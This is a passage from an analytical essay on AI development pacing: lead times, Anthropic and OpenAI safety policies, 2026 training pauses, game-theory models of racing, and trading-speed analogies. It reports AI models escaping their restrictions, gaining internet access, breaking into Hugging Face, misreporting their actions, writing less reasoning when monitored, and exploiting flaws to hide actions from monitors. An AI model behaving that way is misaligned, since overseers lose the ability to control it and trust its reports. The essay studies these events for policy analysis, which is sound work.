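When one developer slows down alone, its lead shrinks by the difference between its speed and its rivals' speed, so the same percentage slowdown erases the lead sooner when everyone is moving faster. In the earlier example where experiments were a bottleneck, AI made research 3.3 times as fast without review and 2.5 times as fast with it. If those are multiples of today's pace, a lead equal to 4 months of progress at today's pace would last 5 months. In the later example, where chips were plentiful, the speeds were about 27 and 7, and the same lead would last six days. No company is near those speeds, but the examples show why a developer might accept a limit now and refuse the same limit in a few years.

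A rival that is speeding up will catch the leader sooner than its present speed implies. If the leader stays at half speed while the rival starts at today's pace and speeds up by a quarter of that pace every month, the 4-month lead lasts 4 months. It would last 8 months if the rival stayed at today's pace.

The formula leaves out what a rival can learn from the leader's published models, for instance by training its own model on their answers. ChinaTalk points out that slower releases leave Chinese developers less to learn from, and this effect can be large. Suppose 40% of a rival's progress comes from studying the leader's models. If the leader drops to 0.5 of today's pace, the rival falls to 0.8, and the 4-month lead would last about 13 months. The 40% is only an illustration, and the effect would weaken once the rival could automate its own research.

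A rival that steals the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can erase most of the lead in a day. This is a reason to use part of a slowdown to improve security, since losing a month of progress to better protection may hurt the leader less than having the whole model stolen.

Competitors can also jump ahead with a new method. Rodriguez gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model rivalled the best American ones in early 2025 despite reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. Such a jump could eliminate the eight months that a leader had calculated it could spare.

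### How large the leads are now

Among the leading American companies, G seems to be small. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Yet at launch it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. Eleven weeks later, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

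In these results, different companies lead on different tests, so none of them could count on a comfortable lead. To estimate a lead in months, one has to divide the difference in scores by how fast scores usually rise. Cunningham and colleagues report that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16 points after February 2025, or roughly one point a month. A company one point ahead on that index therefore has a lead of about a month, and if it slowed to half speed, it would lose that lead in about two months. The five-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is on a different index with its own scale, so it doesn't equal a five-month lead.

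Published models may also be a poor guide to who is ahead. Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A competitor judging OpenAI by Astra's scores would have underestimated it. A company whose published models are two months ahead might have no lead once unreleased models are counted.

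Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how much a slowdown by the leading companies can achieve. Axios reported that these models were closing the gap with the leading companies and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control, but it didn't give the size of the gap in months. If the leading companies halved their pace, open models would catch up in six months if the gap is three months, or in two years if it is a year.

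American officials worry most about China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. His argument is stronger against a long halt than against a modest slowdown. If China kept its current pace, the United States would lose a 4-month lead in 4 months by stopping completely, but in 40 months by slowing 10%. Bessent did not say how large he thinks the American lead is, and the case for or against any particular slowdown depends heavily on its size.

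A company that slows down alone also reduces its country's lead less than its own. Suppose three American companies are 6, 5.5 and 5 months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the first stops for two months while everyone else continues at today's pace, its lead falls to 4 months, but the country's falls only to 5.5 because the second company is now in front. If all three stop, the country's lead falls to 4. The fear of losing to China is therefore a better argument against a national limit than against one company's restraint.

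### What two companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for their rivals in their safety policies. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy began in 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran the company's safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

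Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains this as a collective action problem, the same objection about less careful rivals. A developer that paused while others went ahead would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

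The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still contains two promises to delay. Both apply to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as AI that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress by contributing to research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

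Under the lead formula, the first promise might allow only a short pause. If Anthropic were 4 months ahead and regarded any lead under 2 months as insignificant, it could stop for 2 months against a rival at today's pace, or for 1 month against a rival twice as fast. It would also have trouble meeting the condition about clear evidence, because competitors keep their best models private. Neither promise covers the case that worried critics from the start, a less careful rival close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like that.

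People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change within Anthropic, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said that it was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

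That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic later delayed work that no promise required it to delay. But competitors deciding whether to slow down would want to know what Anthropic will do when slowing down becomes expensive, and they can't learn that from a policy it can rewrite at that moment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) requires safeguards by default. OpenAI may relax these requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

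Rodriguez paraphrases this rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out all the conditions. The conditions do constrain OpenAI, especially the public acknowledgement, because OpenAI would have to defend its decision. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The requirement to stay safer than the rival also gives little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could greatly relax its own and still comply.

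When OpenAI released Astra, it argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient rather than relying on this rule, even though it had concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached that level. The company was still describing the revision as future work on 18 August, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), eleven days after it had found preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level.

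### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the companies were in some ways more cautious than their policies required. On 20 July, after discovering the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its models used to run code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, more than five weeks after the discovery. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

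OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much money they cost. Only part of the work stopped during the halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the episode delayed its main product by weeks at most.

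On 7 August, OpenAI required Astra to run only in more secure research environments, and some researchers found other uses for the chips this freed. By OpenAI's own figures, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% over the following week. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop. Together, these figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, so overall use fell by only about 2%.

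A company that pauses work on one model can still use its hardware for experiments on others, so it loses less than it might seem, but the pause also slows research less. OpenAI lost time on Astra, but whatever it learned from experiments on other models may help with Astra's successors. A review limit that covered only the most capable model would probably be less effective at slowing research for the same reason.

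Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks or more, according to Mynavi News, which reported on Amodei's proposed waiting period as well. Because competitors care about when the next model comes out, this may have hurt Anthropic more than a similar delay to a few experiments, although the company could have used the time to improve the model's design. The delay's effect on sales is unknown.

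OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It said this halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training less than a month after stopping, on 1 October, with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

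OpenAI also held back a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what it had done. It scrapped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It could still sell the original Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra revenue from an improved model. Some of the work on 6.1 presumably went into 6.2.

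The pauses do not appear to have scared investors away. By mid-November OpenAI was raising money at its trillion-dollar valuation and Anthropic was about to go public. OpenAI had postponed its own stock market listing until the following year, but Bloomberg did not link that to the pauses. Both companies might have been worth more without the delays, but nobody can observe that alternative. Customers and investors might also have valued the caution after a summer of security breaches. Any damage from several weeks of delay was too small to see from outside.

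### Why a standing limit would be harder to bear

A company that halts for two weeks loses half a month of its lead if its rival keeps today's pace. A standing limit that held the company to half speed would lose it six months of lead every year, or eighteen months a year if the rival doubled its pace. A company that can withstand the halt might not survive the limit, particularly if its lead is only a month or two.

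OpenAI's pauses were also relatively easy to justify. Its models had just broken into another company's systems or escaped their restrictions, the public knew about it, and engineers had specific faults to fix. Much of the lost time went into security work that the company would have needed eventually. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra's reinforcement learning went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. Under a review limit, a company would have to hold back even when nothing had gone wrong, because people had not finished checking.

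The company ended the pauses when it was satisfied, which is a different standard from human verification. OpenAI had encouraging evidence about Astra. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks along with opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried this, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried it in 56% of the tests. But according to Rodriguez, outside testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

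If OpenAI had kept a rule that people must verify the model before work could resume, its pause would have continued into September with no clear end. Competitive pressure would be strongest during a pause like that, and neither company has yet been in one.

OpenAI has, however, accepted one lasting burden. Since the summer it has run automated monitors on its most capable models during training and evaluation with tools. The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor, so with a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of that work. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

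Work does wait for human judgement on those flagged events, which makes this the closest any of the 2026 measures came to a standing review limit. It is practical because people review so little of the work. Everything the monitors don't flag continues at full speed, so the arrangement depends on the monitors catching what matters. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

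## When rivals would keep or break a shared limit

A company that accepts a standing limit alone loses ground to its rivals every month, so advocates of pacing want the rivals to accept one too. In July 2026 Axios called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. If Axios is right, companies will keep a shared limit only if it is enforced or they fear later retaliation. If their incentives were somewhat different, two selfish rivals would keep the limit as long as each expected the other to.

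### Payoffs for two rivals

Suppose two rivals, A and B, agree to limit their AI research to the speed of human review, and each then either keeps or breaks the limit. Each cell below shows A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks the limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs with four letters. T, the temptation, is what a side gets by breaking the limit while the other keeps it (here 5). R, the reward, is what each gets if both keep it (4). P, the punishment, is what each gets if both break it (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a side gets by keeping the limit while the other breaks it (0).

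If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore breaks the limit either way. B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 4 each by both keeping it. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this prisoner's dilemma, where T is the payoff for breaking the limit alone, R for both keeping it, P for both breaking it, and S for keeping it alone.

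Suppose a lone violator runs a serious risk of losing control of its own AI, so T falls from 5 to 3. If B keeps the limit, A prefers to keep it too, since 4 is more than 3. If B breaks it, A still prefers to break it. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. It is stable for both sides to keep the limit or for both to break it, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

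If two unchecked programmes are also much more dangerous than one, P might fall to −1. If B broke the limit, A would then get 0 by keeping it and −1 by breaking it too. Keeping the limit is now each side's best choice whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

### How beliefs about risk and victory change the game

In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is going to rush, the country has good reason to rush too, because winning means both a lower risk and a better world if people survive. But if neither rushes, the risk might fall to 10%. Rushing alone would then add 40 percentage points of risk, which winning may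 not justify.

Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but illustrative values can turn his example into a payoff table. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared order at 70 (halfway between) and extinction at 0. Breaking the limit alone is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and keeping it together 0.9 × 70 = 63. Keeping it while the rival breaks it is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both break it and each has an even chance of finishing first, the payoff is the average of 50 and 16, or 33. These payoffs make the example a stag hunt, but different beliefs would make it a different game.

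| What the country believes | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's risks | 50 | 63 | 33 | 16 | Stag hunt |
| Risks a tenth as large | 95 | 69 | 66 | 38 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Carlsmith's risks, but a rival's victory is worth 0 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Carlsmith's risks, and if both rush, either side's AI can cause extinction | 50 | 63 | 14 | 16 | Restraint is always best |
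| No risk, and a 90% chance of winning an open race | 100 | 70 | 94 | 40 | The country prefers a race |

Restraint is always best in the fourth row because humanity survives a mutual race only if both sides' safety efforts succeed, which has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). Carlsmith also mentions this possibility. It requires the two sides' failures to be at least partly independent, which is less plausible if both countries use similar methods.

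A stag hunt can still end in a race. Let q be the chance that the rival will keep the limit. With Carlsmith's risks, keeping the limit is worth 63q + 16(1 − q) and breaking it is worth 50q + 33(1 − q), so keeping it is better only if q is above about 57%. A government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not should therefore cheat, even though it would rather have the agreement. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, and that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

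*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe must seem before two states would stop racing. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses never does. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C and, in the harshest version, a safe defeat is worth 0. If the two states are equally capable and speed reliably decides the winner, the paper's formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a stag hunt, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

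A shared limit is harder to keep when the rivals are unequal. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, and C is 3. Under the formulas, in every case the leader pauses and the state behind races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. A shared limit may therefore need to offer more to the state that is behind. The model's assumptions favour pausing in one respect, since a pause is assumed to remove all the risk, whereas Carlsmith's example leaves 10%. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

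### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with the premises of the racers, who hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the best people at every cognitive task, is feasible soon. They expect whoever controls it first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate everyone else. They also hold that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. The paper models this view as a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and then revises three of the numbers.

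They lower P from 2 to 1 because a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They list five largely separate routes to catastrophe, including a preventive war against the country that is about to win. Solving alignment would deal directly with only one of the five. Faster research also doesn't give governments the time they need to pass laws and negotiate treaties. Much of safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, which helps little if the developer would lose too much by stopping.

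They lower T from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate anyone. Its lead may be too small, and a losing country could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise R from 3 to 5, since countries that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. The payoffs are now 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion, using the term "trust dilemma".

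Most of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is about the dangers of a race, but lowering P to 1 doesn't change either country's choice. As long as P is above S, a country still does better by racing against a racing rival, and as long as T is above R, it also does better by racing against a restrained one. The change to T only makes racing and restraint equally good against a restrained rival, so only the increase in R gives each side a positive reason for restraint. That increase is the easiest step to dispute, because two countries could refrain from racing without cooperating on anything else. The argument would be stronger if they had also counted the dangers of haste against a country that races alone, as Carlsmith does. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, and Carlsmith's example has the same order without any bonus for cooperation.

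Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country can influence what its rival does, because if it races, it persuades the rival that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025 they didn't think a race for AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI. That view is harder to defend now that Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has ruled out a pause.

### The reply from those who would race

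Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Many supporters of racing think this is the case. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Against such a rival, breaking the limit is better than keeping it, by 33 to 16, even with Carlsmith's risk estimates.

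The racers have a stronger argument, which holds even if their rival would keep the limit. With the values used above, a country gains by breaking the limit alone if it puts its own risk of causing extinction below 37%. Many people who take the danger seriously put the risk lower than that. Roussel and colleagues report that median expert forecasts of extinction from AI are often around 5%, although those forecasts cover the whole transition to superintelligence rather than a reckless race specifically. At risks like these, a government can rationally break the limit after weighing a small chance of disaster against a large chance of leading the world.

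Breaking the limit can also be rational despite a high risk of extinction if a country finds its rival's victory intolerable. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and someone who believes this may value a world led by China at 0, the same as extinction. A shared order halfway between victory and defeat is then worth 50. Keeping the limit together is worth 45 and breaking it alone is worth 50, so the government would accept a 50% risk of extinction to avoid sharing power. With Carlsmith's risks, breaking the limit alone is the better choice whenever the country values its rival's victory below about 11.

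Even so, a government in this position has a reason to want an enforceable agreement, because each side gets 25 if both reason as it does but would get 45 under an effective limit. The racers' argument shows that a country would break an unenforced limit. It counts against the limit itself only for a country that would prefer a race to the limit, such as one that sees no danger and is confident of winning.

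*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a round-by-round game with that preference built in. Each player gets 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both play safe. Playing safe together gives a higher total payoff only if the risk that builds up over the race can exceed about 13%. Below that level neither player would want a limit, so evidence about the danger would do more than better enforcement to bring about an agreement.

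### How much safety competing teams give up

In the payoff tables each side has two choices, but a developer can also cut its precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

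The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than another team's winning, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and there it has added a risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

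s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
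| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. The danger is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that can see a close competitor knows it must cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to take the risk. But knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when everything is public and 56% when each team knows only its own capability.

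Some of these assumptions fit the AI industry in 2026. Several developers are close together, and precautions slow them down, as happened with OpenAI's monitoring and pauses. Their knowledge of one another falls between the last two columns, because they can test each other's published models but not unreleased ones.

The model assumes a race with a single finishing line, which fits AI development badly. Only the winner's safety counts in the model, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and no company had won the race. The model also doesn't allow a disaster to be worse for a team than a hated rival's victory, so it may understate how careful teams would be if they feared extinction. Finally, each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can respond to a rival's haste by rushing too. The prospect of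 that response may give them a reason to hold back.

### When the threat of retaliation keeps a limit in place

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma may keep a limit if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B choose every month, with the payoffs from the first table, and each follows a rule called a grim trigger: keep the limit until either side breaks it, then break it every month after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. δ is lower for a government that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

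A side that always keeps the limit gets R every month, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ). A side that breaks it gets T this month and P in every later month, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a violator gains while the other side still keeps the limit, and the bottom is how much it loses once retaliation begins. With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 1, δ must be at least 1/4, so even fairly impatient rivals would keep the limit. If the payoff from cheating rises to T = 20, δ must be at least 16/19, or about 0.84. A limit that rivals keep while AI brings in modest profits could therefore fail as the technology comes closer to giving one side a decisive advantage, even if nobody has become less trustworthy.

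The condition so far assumes that the other side learns of a violation within a month. If detection takes n months, the violator collects T for n months before the punishment starts, and δ in the condition becomes δⁿ. Suppose each side values next month's payoff at 97% of this month's, so that δ = 0.97. With T = 20, the limit holds if detection takes five months (0.97⁵ is about 0.86) but not if it takes six (0.97⁶ is about 0.83). With T = 5, it would hold even if detection took more than three years.

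Under the grim trigger, a single false alarm would end the agreement for good. Rivals would probably prefer a temporary punishment, but this deters less, so they would need faster detection or more patience to make up for it.

### Breakout time and detection time

All of this assumes that retaliation can still hurt the violator. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain an advantage that the others can no longer reverse. Suppose that breakout takes six months and detection takes eight. The violator gets T for six months and then, say, 10 a month from its decisive advantage. By the time the others discover the violation, they can no longer push its payoff down to P. It receives more than R every month, so breaking the limit is the better choice at any value of δ. A patient government has even more reason to break it, because it cares more about the long period of dominance after breakout.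 The others must also detect the violation early enough to respond before breakout, and a day's notice would leave them little they could do.

Breakout time would shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a decisive lead is six months of progress at today's pace, and the parties to the limit work at half that pace. A violator that secretly works at double today's pace gains 1.5 months of lead every month and breaks out in four months. One working at ten times today's pace breaks out in about 19 days. Inspections every three months could catch the slower violator in time but would probably come too late for the faster one. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead is. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that it would have to be very large, the other parties would have longer to react.

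The speed of detection also affects a violator's chance of winning the race that follows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that this chance might be close to 50% if the other side finds out quickly, and much higher if the violator can first build a substantial lead. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival with a 50% chance of winning would expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 from breaking the agreement, so it would keep it. With a 90% chance, it would expect 1.44 and break it.

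Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking companies would pace themselves without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than companies can advance capabilities. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If this hazard is low, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not, while the reverse is true if it is high. In between, both are stable, much as in a stag hunt, and a company's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do, even when little is at stake. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make it race.

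Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide their progress for a time. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, a violator that stays hidden for six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at top speed. In the middle range of hazard, the threat of a race therefore sustains pacing only if the hidden period is short enough. The longest hidden period that still allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard. With the profit and discount rates from one of their examples and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that period about seven times as long.

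When the hazard is low, the companies would rather race even if they could detect every violation immediately. A shared limit can hold however long detection takes if the hazard is high enough, because a company that got ahead in secret would put itself in too much danger. So a breakout time shorter than the detection time defeats a limit only if the violator still expects to benefit from winning. The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, and if they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace themselves at lower levels of danger.

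Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing access to a company, could make pacing easier to sustain by revealing progress before an AI model is released. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams Armstrong and colleagues describe have no agreement to protect and can respond to what they learn only by cutting precautions before the race is over. Inspectors might provide most of the benefit with less danger by reporting whether a company had kept the limit but not how close it was to its next breakthrough.

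## Limits on decision speed in financial markets and the military

Computers already trade shares and direct some defensive weapons faster than anyone can check their decisions. A trading firm or an army that slows down alone is in much the same position as an AI company that alone limits itself to human review speed, because its rivals can act first. Stock exchanges and regulators have still slowed trading in several ways, and one kind of limit has lasted for decades, but armed forces have found it harder to limit the speed of their decisions.

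### The race for speed in electronic trading

On most stock exchanges, a computer processes orders one at a time as they arrive. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the gap between its two prices. Suppose one is offering to sell at £10.01 when the price of a related investment jumps, and everyone can see that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer while five other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all six are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first one time in six. Otherwise, one of the other firms buys a £10.05 share for £10.01.

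In what economists call latency arbitrage, trading firms profit purely from speed, since none of them knows anything that the others don't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute this to the design of the market. They compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. The two prices moved almost together over a minute but hardly did over a thousandth of a second, so one was often briefly too cheap relative to the other. As competition made traders faster, these gaps went from typically lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed.

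When high-frequency traders race each other to trade or cancel, ordinary market data include only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) also covers the failed attempts. It uses 2.2 billion messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

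The average race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost about 0.5 basis points across all trading, or £5 for every £100,000 traded. They think a market design without latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade promptly, by 17%. Their figure of about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets is less certain, because they extrapolated it from one exchange.

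To see why no trader drops out of the race unless the others do, suppose six equally fast firms compete for £60 million a year and each spends £10 million on speed. Each wins £10 million and keeps nothing. If all six used ordinary equipment costing £1 million, each would still win £10 million and keep £9 million. But if one firm kept buying speed, it would win the full £60 million and keep £50 million. A firm that used ordinary equipment against five fast rivals would win nothing and lose £1 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Investors pay for it because market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses they expect.

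### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, at least 35 times the most common length of a trading race in London. An investor can ask IEX to buy at the midpoint of the best prices across all American exchanges. When prices change elsewhere, IEX's computer updates the investor's order at once, while a fast trader's order to exploit the old price is still travelling through the coil.

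The delay helps an ordinary fixed-price offer much less, because the market maker's cancellation also has to go through the coil. Whoever would have arrived first without the delay still does.

IEX imposed the delay on itself, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved it in 2016 over the objections of rival exchanges. Traders who disliked it could use about a dozen other exchanges, and most did. IEX survived but handled only a few per cent of American share trading. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

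### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges instead hold frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then execute all trades at the single price where supply meets demand.

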